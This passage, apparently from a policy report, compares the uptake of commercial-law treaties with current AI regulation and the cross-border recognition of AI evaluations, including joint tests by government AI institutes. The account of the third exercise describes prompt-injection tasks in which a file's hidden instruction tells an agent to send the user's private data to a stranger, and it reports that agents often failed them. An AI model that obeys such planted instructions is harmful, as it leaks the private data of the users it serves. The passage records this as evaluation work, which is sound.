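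Membership in a convention shows what governments have accepted, which can be far from what people use. Many large firms exclude the CISG by contract, and India had belonged to the Cape Town system for fifteen years when its insolvency law kept lessors from repossessing Go First's aircraft. How long a convention takes to enter into force depends partly on how many ratifications its drafters required. The New York Convention needed three, while the Rotterdam Rules need twenty and have five.

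The treaties also differ in age, so it helps to compare them at the same age. Fourteen years after its adoption, the CISG had some forty members, according to Evans's *Uniform Law* (1994). The Hamburg Rules had about twenty at that age, and the Space Protocol had one, according to UNIDROIT's *Space Protocol* (2026). Even successful treaties start slowly. Estrella Faria found that only three of the nineteen states that signed the CISG before September 1981 ratified it within five years. Ghana and Venezuela had still not ratified it in September 2026. The 2019 Judgments Convention may therefore gain more members.

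The most serious gap in these cases is that they leave out projects that never became treaties or laws, such as the Hague draft on judgments that collapsed in 2001, the Swiss plan for a general contract convention and the EU's optional sales law. Counting only finished texts makes harmonization look easier than it was.

Hoekstra noticed that commercial law conventions tend to end up with either 90 or more members or fewer than 20. UNCITRAL's September 2026 status table roughly fits this pattern. Of its thirteen conventions, two have more than 90 members and nine have fewer than 25. The other two are the Hamburg Rules, with 36, and a 1974 convention on time limits for claims under sales contracts, with 30. If each state decided on the merits alone, more conventions should fall in the middle, so the gap suggests that states decide partly on what other states do.

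### When a state gains by joining

Kozuka (2007), in *The Economic Implications of Uniformity in Law*, uses the rule about which side of the road to drive on to explain why states might adopt matching rules. Neither side is better, but a difference between neighbours causes accidents and discourages travel. Suppose two states each get 10 if their rules match and −5 if they do not. If their rules differ, a state that adopts its neighbour's rule gains 15.

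Changing the rule also costs money, and Kozuka suggests that countries still drive on different sides because the benefit of switching is too small to justify the cost. If new signs and junctions cost 12, the state that switches goes from −5 to −2, so it should switch. If they cost 20, it ends up at −10 and is better off not switching. But its neighbour would gain 15 from the switch without doing anything, so the two together would be 10 better off. The neighbour would have to pay the state more than 5 to make switching worthwhile. Private-law conventions don't normally provide for such payments. The nearest equivalent is the discount on export credit for airlines whose governments accept the rules that aircraft lenders want.

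States also usually prefer their own rule. Suppose the first state values driving on the left at 12 and on the right at 8, and the second state values them the other way round. Both still do better with any common rule than with different rules, but each does best if the other one switches, so both may wait. If the first state instead values the other rule at −8, it should refuse to switch even if switching is free. States with large merchant fleets seem to have seen the Hamburg Rules this way.

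Kozuka concludes that a state has reason to join a uniform law in three situations. One is the pure road case, where the difference between national laws is itself a problem. This is rare in commerce, because firms can settle most points in the contract and need to pay for advice on a foreign law only once. It matters more for rules on which country's law governs a deal, because two courts applying different rules can reach contradictory judgments about the same deal.

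A state may also join because the uniform law is better than its own. That works among states that want the same thing, as most did under the Hague Rules until countries that owned cargo rather than ships asked for a different division of risk.

In the last situation, the uniform law is worse than the state's own but keeps out a foreign law that is worse still. In Kozuka's example, a sale under state A's law is worth 298 to the seller and 502 to the buyer. State B's law lets sellers escape their contracts in a rare crisis, so the same sale is worth 307 to the seller and 198 to the buyer. A seller with enough bargaining power will insist on B's law to gain 9, and the buyer will lose 304. A uniform law that gives the seller 299 and the buyer 302 is much worse than A's law but much better than B's. State A may want it if its firms are mostly buyers.

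A weakness of the example is that a buyer who stands to lose 304 could pay the seller 10 to accept A's law. Kozuka replies that state A may want to spare its buyers the payment, or that buyers may need assurance that the seller will not turn to B's law later. Japan's accession to the CISG fits the example only loosely. The country's Civil Code worked, but a shared law saved Japanese firms from arguing with Chinese partners over whose law should govern.

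Kozuka offers no data, and nobody has measured the switching costs, so one can use the model to explain almost any case of low membership after the fact. It is more useful before a project starts, for rejecting proposals that fit none of the three situations.

### Why popular treaties are hard to change

Kozuka adds a network effect, in which a scheme becomes more valuable to each member as others join. The effect is strongest for procedural rules, because their content matters less to a state than how many other states follow them. A state that joins the New York Convention can expect its firms' arbitral awards to be enforceable in 172 other countries, while one that joins the Judgments Convention gains 33 partners, most of them in the EU. The network effect also explains the gap between large and small memberships, because a treaty attracts more members once it reaches a certain size, and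 outsiders have little reason to join one that stays small.

The same effect makes a successful treaty hard to amend. When air travel was new, the 1929 Warsaw Convention protected airlines by limiting what they owed to injured passengers. A 1955 protocol raised the limit, but the United States still thought it too low and came close to leaving the convention. Evans recounts that the airlines prevented this in 1966 by agreeing among themselves to pay up to $75,000 per passenger on journeys to or from the United States. Further protocols adopted in 1975 were still not in force in the United States in 1994, and a new convention replaced the system only in 1999. Kozuka reports a similar problem with the convention on road haulage, whose limit on compensation is now extremely low.

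Evans hoped quicker revision procedures would help, and cited as an example a 1991 convention on the liability of port and terminal operators. That convention has four members and has never entered into force. UNCITRAL's 2005 convention on electronic communications instead states how electronic messages satisfy older treaties, including the New York Convention. About twenty states have joined it, so it changes nothing for most members of the New York Convention.

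A uniform law also ends competition between legislators to find a better rule. This matters little for sales law, which firms can exclude, but more for consumer protection or bankruptcy law, which they cannot. Kozuka concedes, though, that nobody has shown how well such competition works.

### Vague rules and rules that favour someone

Stephan (1999), in *The Futility of Unification and Harmonization in International Commercial Law*, doubts that the experts who draft these texts produce good law. Stephan treats them as private legislatures and predicts that they will write either vague rules that hardly restrict national judges or precise rules that benefit particular interest groups. Stephan would instead give firms more freedom to choose a national law for their contracts.

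The two texts with the most at stake for business, the CISG and the Aircraft Protocol, differ in precision. The CISG relies on terms such as "reasonable time" and "fundamental" breach, which judges tend to interpret according to their own national law. The Aircraft Protocol is precise, and it favours lenders and manufacturers. Kozuka explains that when delegates objected to a provision, the drafters deliberately kept the wording clear and let states opt out, instead of making it vague enough for everyone to accept. But the industry's forecast of the benefits compared the draft only with existing law, not with a version that made more concessions, so nobody knows how much of the advantage to lenders was necessary.

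Stephan's argument fits recognition less well. The New York Convention's grounds for refusing an award are fairly precise, but they help whoever won the arbitration, whether buyer or seller, and an apostille favours no industry. Freer choice of law is also a limited remedy. Two firms can choose the law for their own contract, but an airline and its bank cannot decide by contract how the bank ranks against the airline's other creditors.

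Evans and Estrella Faria, who both defended harmonization while leading UNIDROIT, had several replies. Evans pointed out that many contracts do not name a governing law, so their parties have not made the choice Stephan relies on. Firms that do choose can exclude the CISG, so it competes with national laws instead of replacing them. That answers Stephan's objection for sales law but not for rules that firms cannot exclude. Evans also thought it unlikely that forty states, including five of the G7, would have joined a bad convention. This is weak evidence, because states can join a mediocre convention because others have, although that could hardly explain why the first ten joined.

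Estrella Faria argued that critics often compare an international compromise with an idealised national law and forget how badly parliaments draft, but accepted that lobbying was a legitimate concern. Estrella Faria proposed that the harmonizing bodies publish the results of their consultations with business and study the economic effects before starting a project. Seventeen years later, UNIDROIT's council has authorised publication of a guide to the economic evaluation of commercial law reform, according to its *Summary Conclusions* (2026). Stephan's suspicion is also still relevant. UNIDROIT's *Proposal from Mexico UK and AWG for the 2026 2028 Work Programme* (2026) lists the Aviation Working Group, the aircraft industry's body, as a co-sponsor of a new project alongside two governments.

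### Who brings a treaty to parliament

Stephan worries that lobbies have too much influence over a text, while Hoekstra argues that a text makes no progress without a lobby. Hoekstra uses the political scientist John Kingdon's idea of a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a political opportunity coincide. Commercial law seldom gets one, because differences between sales laws cause no disasters or headlines and ministers win no votes by removing them. Only an organised interest can therefore push a convention onto the legislative agenda.

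The firms that would gain most from harmonization are usually too small to lobby for it, and large firms can buy legal advice instead. General contract law has less support than shipping or aviation law because every company both buys and sells, so no industry campaigns to harmonize it. The harmonizing bodies lack the money to make up for this. A former head of UNIDROIT said that its yearly budget for promoting its treaties would cover three transatlantic airfares. The Aviation Working Group, by contrast, has 50 members and a network of more than 300 law firms. UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Cape Town Convention and the Aircraft Protocol* (2026) credits the group with driving the protocol's implementation, including by helping governments prepare the declarations that earn the export-credit discount.

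Britain's inaction on the CISG supports Hoekstra, as does the contrast between aircraft and satellites. The Rotterdam Rules fit less well. Hoekstra attributes their failure to opposition from the shipping industry, but the major shipowners' organisations welcomed them, and the objections came from shippers, freight forwarders and American ports. Manufacturers support the protocol on mining and farm equipment, but it has only one member. But 130 states joined the Apostille Convention without pressure from an industry like aviation, probably because it is easy to apply and saves officials work. A lobby therefore helps when joining is burdensome, but is neither always necessary nor sufficient.

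Hoekstra also expects treaties to do better where states have little law of their own to change, as with air travel in 1929. By contrast, UNCITRAL's 2001 convention on the transfer of unpaid invoices would have required most states to make significant changes. It is not in force and has two members, Liberia and the United States. But a new field does not guarantee success. No state has enacted UNCITRAL's 2022 law on trust services, and satellite finance was fairly new when the Space Protocol failed.

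### Does recognition spread further than uniform rules?

The New York and Apostille conventions have the most members, and both require states to accept a foreign result without changing their own rules about who is right. The CISG, which replaces national rules, has 97 members, and the Hamburg and Rotterdam Rules have far fewer. Recognition may be the easier route, but membership counts alone don't establish that.

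Recognition has been less successful for court judgments, the closest relative of arbitral awards. After half a century of effort and two worldwide conventions, 33 members recognise each other's judgments under the newer one. Recognition of product testing has also been limited, since American regulators let only three of the six sectors in the 1998 agreement operate before 2017. Recognition can also be slow to start. UNCITRAL's 2022 convention on court-ordered sales of ships, which makes other countries honour the buyer's title, needed only three ratifications but did not enter into force until February 2026, and it has five members.

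The aircraft finance protocol creates a new property right and changes what happens in a bankruptcy, which is about as deep as private law goes, yet 87 states accepted it. Less ambitious rules can do worse than ambitious ones even on the same subject. Evans notes that conventions on which country's law governs a sale have done poorly compared with the CISG, even though they leave every state's sales law unchanged.

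Recognition and uniform rules also overlap in practice. Governments accept foreign chemical data because laboratories follow common test guidelines, and since 2014 they have accepted higher-level security certificates only where the products share a profile. EU states enforce each other's judgments under common rules on jurisdiction. Except for the documents and awards where little depends on the issuing state, recognition has usually come with some uniform rules, often on method rather than on the final standard.

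### The conditions that hold across the cases

Every widely accepted text gave states some benefit that did not depend on everyone else joining. The Aircraft Protocol and the e-commerce law are the clearest cases. When the benefit depended on a state's partners joining, as with the CISG and the Rotterdam Rules, cautious states waited for those partners to join first.

Governments also kept control over decisions for which their own public would blame them. They can refuse to enforce an arbitral award that violates public policy, ban a pesticide after accepting the data, or ground an aircraft. This condition is necessary but far from sufficient. The Judgments Convention allows more exceptions than the New York Convention but has a fifth as many members, so adding exceptions will not persuade states to join a text that offers them too little.

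The groups or agencies whose cooperation an arrangement needed did not expect to lose from it. Satellite operators could persuade governments to stay out, and the FDA could wait until relying on European drug inspections suited it.

The amount of checking also had to match what the receiving state was asked to accept. A register is enough to confirm a signature. Safety findings needed a common method, inspection of the foreign inspectors and continued monitoring, and people suffered when that checking failed, as with Guatemalan adoptions and the 737 MAX. Arbitral awards are accepted without any government inspecting the foreign arbitrators, but the two firms chose those arbitrators themselves, and one of the firms bears the loss if the award is wrong.

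## What AI laws and standards require today, and which results count abroad

Governments had regulated drugs, electrical goods and aircraft for decades before they considered accepting each other's checks. Their AI rules are mostly less than three years old, and some do not apply yet. A developer that wants one country's evaluation to count in another needs to know what each regime checks, who checks it, and whether a foreign result is useful there. As of December 2026, a foreign result has legal effect almost nowhere, often because the regime produces no official results to exchange.

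### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and for the general-purpose models they are built on. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, or because it serves a purpose on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, policing and biometric identification. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs and technical documents, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and resistance to attack.

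For most purposes on the list, providers assess their own systems. Suppose an Indian firm sells the Polish pump factory a program that ranks job applicants. The firm checks the program against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, registers the program in an EU database and appoints a representative in the EU. It can do the assessment in India because no outside body has to approve the program. Only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, and their providers can avoid this by following harmonised standards, the European standards that create a presumption of conformity.

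AI in a regulated product goes through that product's own procedure, so the notified body that approves a medical device also assesses the AI in it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act and confirmed that adding AI to a product does not by itself require an outside assessor. If the product's law lets a maker certify its own product after following harmonised standards, the maker can still do so, provided it also follows standards that cover every AI requirement.

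Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that these borrowed procedures do not adequately reflect risks specific to AI. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which would have more work if more products needed accredited assessors. Their objection is still a good one, because putting an unpredictable model in a product that never needed an outside assessor does not make the product high-risk under the product rules.

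### Foreign assessors under the AI Act

*Article 39* of the EU AI Act allows an assessment body from outside the EU to do a notified body's work if the EU has an agreement with the body's country and the body either meets the act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. *Recital 127*, part of the act's non-binding preamble, urges the European Commission to seek mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

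This is the same narrow form of recognition that the EU and the United States tried in 1998. An Indian body would test a face-recognition system against the EU's requirements, and a certificate that the system met Indian law would not count in the EU. Article 39 also matters only where the act requires an outside assessor, so it does not help the firm with the recruitment program, whose main expense is meeting the requirements.

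By August 2027 the European Commission must identify where other EU product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicate requirements. The act has no similar procedure for foreign laws.

### Late standards and postponed duties

Without technical standards, providers cannot easily tell what "suitable accuracy" means for a given system. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows how late these standards are. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that date and a second in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft with enough support in consultation could skip the usual final vote, with any comments held for the next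 version.

The EU then postponed the duties themselves. Most high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without new certification until it significantly changes the design. This favours products that stay the same for years, since a developer that retrains its model every few months may soon lose the exemption.

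EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the act, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the provider's quality management system, including governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A provider that follows it can presume that its management system complies with the act, but the presumption does not cover the accuracy or security of its product.

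The same committee has published 18 documents and is working on 35 more, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Most of the published documents have no legal effect under the act. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is due for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the first high-risk rules apply. The Commission must then review it, which took about three months for EN 18286. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) made a different complaint, that outsiders could not see well enough how the standards were made.

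The delay has technical causes too. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that the same model can answer the same question differently each time, so a standard has to define how much variation is acceptable. They also argue that a general AI standard cannot set pass marks, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards for the methods and separate profiles for each sector's limits. The Common Criteria for security products work in much the same way, and governments limited recognition under them where there was no shared profile.

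### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to have. Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. No notified body is involved. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers, and since August 2026 it has been able to test models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines.

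Most large developers have signed a code of practice that describes how to meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must give named roles responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and independently checking that this management works. The code also requires independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or its provider has searched and found nobody qualified.

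The outside evaluators must be skilled and independent but don't need an office in the EU, so a provider can include an American or British evaluator's work in the file it submits. The AI Office does not have to accept the evaluator's conclusions. Following the code gives a provider less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because the code creates no presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards on general-purpose models.

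### The American framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A voluntary framework lets developers of such models give the government early access and also provides for access by selected partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

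Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July it received approval for a general launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank consistently criticizes the administration, but a developer that had watched Anthropic withdraw its models would hardly feel free to refuse a request. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in individual companies without clear rules.

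The administration completed the framework in early August but has not published it, so outsiders do not know whether it gives any credit for foreign evaluations. Foreign authorities can't make much use of American results either, since they know neither the test nor the pass mark. OpenAI could tell the EU's AI Office that American officials had cleared a model, but that would show only that they found its hacking abilities acceptable, and nothing about biological weapons.

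Bills before Congress would write federal AI testing into law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. None had become law by 4 December. A bipartisan draft that the law firm Pillsbury described in June would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, but the three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

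### California's clause on equivalent rules

The most important state law is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenues above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths, and how it uses outside assessors. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside assessors were involved. The company chooses the tests and the limits. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework or misleading the public, but it issues no certificate that another country could accept.

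California's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's systemic-risk duties but outside California's law, so its developer would have nothing from California to show the AI Office.

California's SB 53 lets developers follow equivalent federal rules in place of its own, but only for incident reports. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, even if that document does not require reports to California. A developer that then breaks the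 federal rule also breaks California law. The office must end the arrangement if the federal rule becomes weaker.

California's clause is a careful form of managed recognition, with an equivalence test, a formal choice by the developer and a duty to withdraw recognition. Foreign rules can't qualify, and the clause doesn't cover evaluations. California gave up control over where developers report accidents but kept its own rules on what they must publish about risk.

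### Five other countries

| Country | What the rules check | Who checks | Does a foreign result count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Whether public generative AI services produce banned or harmful content | The provider or a firm it hires, then the internet regulator | The 2023 measures have no procedure for it |
| South Korea | Risk management for "high-impact" systems and the largest models | The provider; a ministry can investigate | No general rule accepts one |
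| Japan | No required test; the 2025 act relies on guidelines and government advice | Companies themselves | There is no official check for it to replace |
| Singapore | Companies' claims about matters such as fairness and robustness, under the voluntary AI Verify scheme | The company or a tester it chooses | Official comparisons show where other frameworks overlap |
| United Kingdom | Whatever each sector's law requires; frontier models by agreement | Sector regulators; the AI Security Institute for frontier models | Only through sector rules |

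China's testing requirement is the most specific. A national standard requires providers to test their service with at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to 90 per cent of them. The risks it lists include discrimination and infringement of privacy, but also content that opposes the country's political system. A European regulator would have little use for results on the political questions, and China would not let a European evaluator mark the answers.

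Singapore has worked with the American standards agency NIST to match AI Verify, item by item, with NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risk, and has published a similar comparison with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A firm that has completed one can see which parts of the other it has already covered, which saves work, but the comparisons don't oblige any authority to accept the result. The United Kingdom accepts many kinds of product with the EU's CE mark, so a European assessment of AI in one of those products may count there without a reciprocal agreement.

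Governments can exchange results only if they have working systems for producing them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions and organisation but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public documents may omit what agencies do in secret, as the American framework shows, but secret arrangements do little to help countries recognise each other's results.

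### Certifying the organisation

The AI certificate most easily accepted abroad is the one for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality. An auditor checks that an organisation has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, reviews its own work and corrects mistakes. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly follow-up audits. Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Google hold one for at least some of their services.

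The auditor checks a developer's procedures without testing its models. If a developer worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor looks for a procedure for assessing that danger and for records showing that staff follow it. Each developer also sets its own risk criteria, so two certified developers could get the same alarming score on the same test and make different decisions. One could release its model while the other held its model back, without either losing its certificate.

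ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from accredited auditors can be accepted abroad through the accreditation networks that already cover other management systems, and since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the auditors. Certification mainly helps companies reassure business customers. It creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, for which the European committee wrote EN 18286. The two standards overlap substantially, but ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation meet objectives it sets itself, whereas EN 18286 is meant to ensure that its products comply with the act. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has probably done part of the work for EN 18286, but still has to show that it meets the remaining requirements.

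### The Council of Europe's convention

The only binding international treaty devoted to AI in general is a framework convention that links AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. They must also provide remedies for human-rights violations and have measures to identify and reduce risks, which can include testing before release. The convention does not cover defence, and countries need not apply it to their national-security activities.

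The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private actors, each member declares whether it will apply the convention's obligations or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". A member may not ignore the private sector, but it decides which measures are appropriate, so the text puts little pressure on a government that prefers voluntary guidance for its AI companies. Negotiators accepted this option partly to keep the United States involved, which wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector.

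The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, to enter into force. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but none had ratified it a year later. Ratification would not make evaluations interoperable, because the convention requires participating countries to assess risks but specifies no test and does not oblige them to accept one another's findings.

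### What the private-law bodies do on AI

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, sets rules for contracts made by software. Suppose the Polish factory's purchasing software orders 500 pumps from the seller's software when the factory needed five, and no person saw the order. Under Article 5, the contract is not invalid merely because software made it. Article 7 attributes the software's action to a person or company, normally the one using it, so the factory could not avoid the contract by blaming its program. An optional article lets states protect the factory if it could not reasonably have expected the order and the seller knew or should have known that. The model law does not cover whether the software was safe to use.

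The Hague Conference has done less. Its secretariat reported in *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) that it was only monitoring AI, because expert groups on digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens had a higher priority. It is watching for problems such as where to locate the parties when software makes a contract, which country's law then applies, and when a court might refuse a foreign judgment about AI on grounds of public policy. The members' council would have to decide on any move to drafting.

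UNCITRAL has also begun exploratory work on digital payments and online platforms. The platform proposal includes common standards of diligence for operators and may lead to a model law, but its subject is fair dealing in digital trade, not safety. UNIDROIT's planned study of civil liability for digital risks is the most relevant to safety, because the prospect of paying damages can make developers more careful. But the study would not settle which tests a model must pass before release, and nothing the three bodies have adopted does so either.

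## How far one evaluator can rely on another's AI tests

Almost no AI law requires a regulator to accept a foreign evaluation, but regulators could choose to rely on one, as drug regulators rely on each other's factory inspections. They would first need to know what the foreign result means. Suppose again that an evaluator in country A gives a model 200 tasks on making a biological weapon and reports that the model completed 15 per cent of them. Country B can use that figure only if its own evaluator would have got roughly the same one.

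### What a result depends on

A score describes a model in a particular set-up. The evaluator chooses which version of the model to test and which company hosts it. A host may limit how much text the model can take in, or store its internal numbers less precisely to save money, and either can make the model weaker. The evaluator also decides how to word the instructions, how much reasoning the model may do, how many attempts it gets, and its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Agents, models that act in several steps, also need tools, such as a way to run code, and scaffolding, the software that connects the model to those tools.

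Whether safeguards are on during a test matters most when the test measures dangerous abilities. If A's evaluator leaves on the filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, it measures what an ordinary user could get from the model. If B's evaluator turns them off, it measures what someone who stole the model could get. Both are sensible things to measure, but the scores are not comparable.

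Evaluators also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends adjusting the prompts on some of the tasks, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and scoring the model on the rest. Otherwise evaluators may tailor the prompts to the questions and report a score that the model could not repeat on new ones. Two teams that follow this advice can still get different scores if one spends two days on prompts and the other spends two weeks.

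A simple program can then mark multiple-choice answers, but written answers need human graders or a second model acting as judge.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members have published three joint tests, which they designed mainly to improve their methods rather than to judge the models.

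| Exercise | Models tested | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual benchmark | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each |
| July 2025 | Four unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking puzzles | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; the UK, the EU and Australia for hacking |

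In the first exercise, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each maths problem, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet Singapore's team found that the model answered 89.9 per cent of problems correctly, while the American team found 96.4 per cent. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams compared code and logs and found that their programs set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer differently. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2, and Britain's was 94.8.

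On the reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The model scored 82.7 with the American instructions, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with Britain's. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a limit of 80, the model would have failed in the United States and passed in the other two countries. Sharing code could not remove this difference, because no team had made a mistake. Reporting the range of scores across several prompting methods, as the institutes did, at least shows the difference.

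The second exercise showed that language and law can affect test results. Native speakers at the institutes checked a judge model's verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones, but on less than 5 per cent in some other languages. The judge often approved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details anyway. Most languages had few human graders, so some of the variation may come from the graders. Canada's team also found that some requests no longer tested for misuse in Canada. For example, T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright there since 2016, so a model that reproduces it does not infringe Canadian copyright.

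In the third exercise, agents faced 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks asked outright for help with a crime, while others required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one agent acted safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two judge models disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, usually because the models were too lenient. Errors this frequent could hide much of the difference between the agents.

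Agents can also get a good safety score for the wrong reason. One agent protected private data better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team attributed this to the agent having trouble following the planted instructions in Farsi, and expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The exercises also provide little evidence of how evaluators outside a few experienced teams would perform. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan staff, who were best able to spot the Kiswahili errors, had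 little control over those models. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and the paper found no later exercise.

### How much of a score is chance

In Country A's test, the model completed 30 of the 200 tasks, or 15 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample of all the similar tasks the evaluator could have set, the standard error of a proportion p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from 10 to 20 per cent. B's limit was 10 per cent and A's was 20, so the model's true rate could be close to either. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many tasks.

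Results also vary from one attempt to the next. In the hacking part of the third exercise, two models had ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles from one benchmark. One model solved 57 per cent of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model 49 per cent. An evaluator who allows only one attempt per puzzle will therefore get a somewhat different list of solved puzzles each time they run the test.

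How evaluators combine the attempts matters even more. If a model solves a puzzle on 20 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A company choosing a reliable assistant would want the 20 per cent figure, but a government worried about an attacker who can keep trying would want the 89 per cent figure. If A reports one figure and B expects the other, they may disagree about a model that behaved identically in both countries.

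Britain's institute developed a statistical method, HiBayES, to separate these sources of variation. It groups attempts by task and tasks by benchmark, so ten attempts at one puzzle do not count as ten different puzzles. In the hacking tests, the choice of benchmark affected success far more than the wording of the prompt or the removal of one tool. Temperature affected one model but not the other. Small differences in set-up therefore look less worrying than they did after the first exercise, but the teams tried only two variations of the prompt and two of the tools, on two models, and the intervals remained wide. Bugs in the test environment appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's, so the scores may understate both models' abilities.

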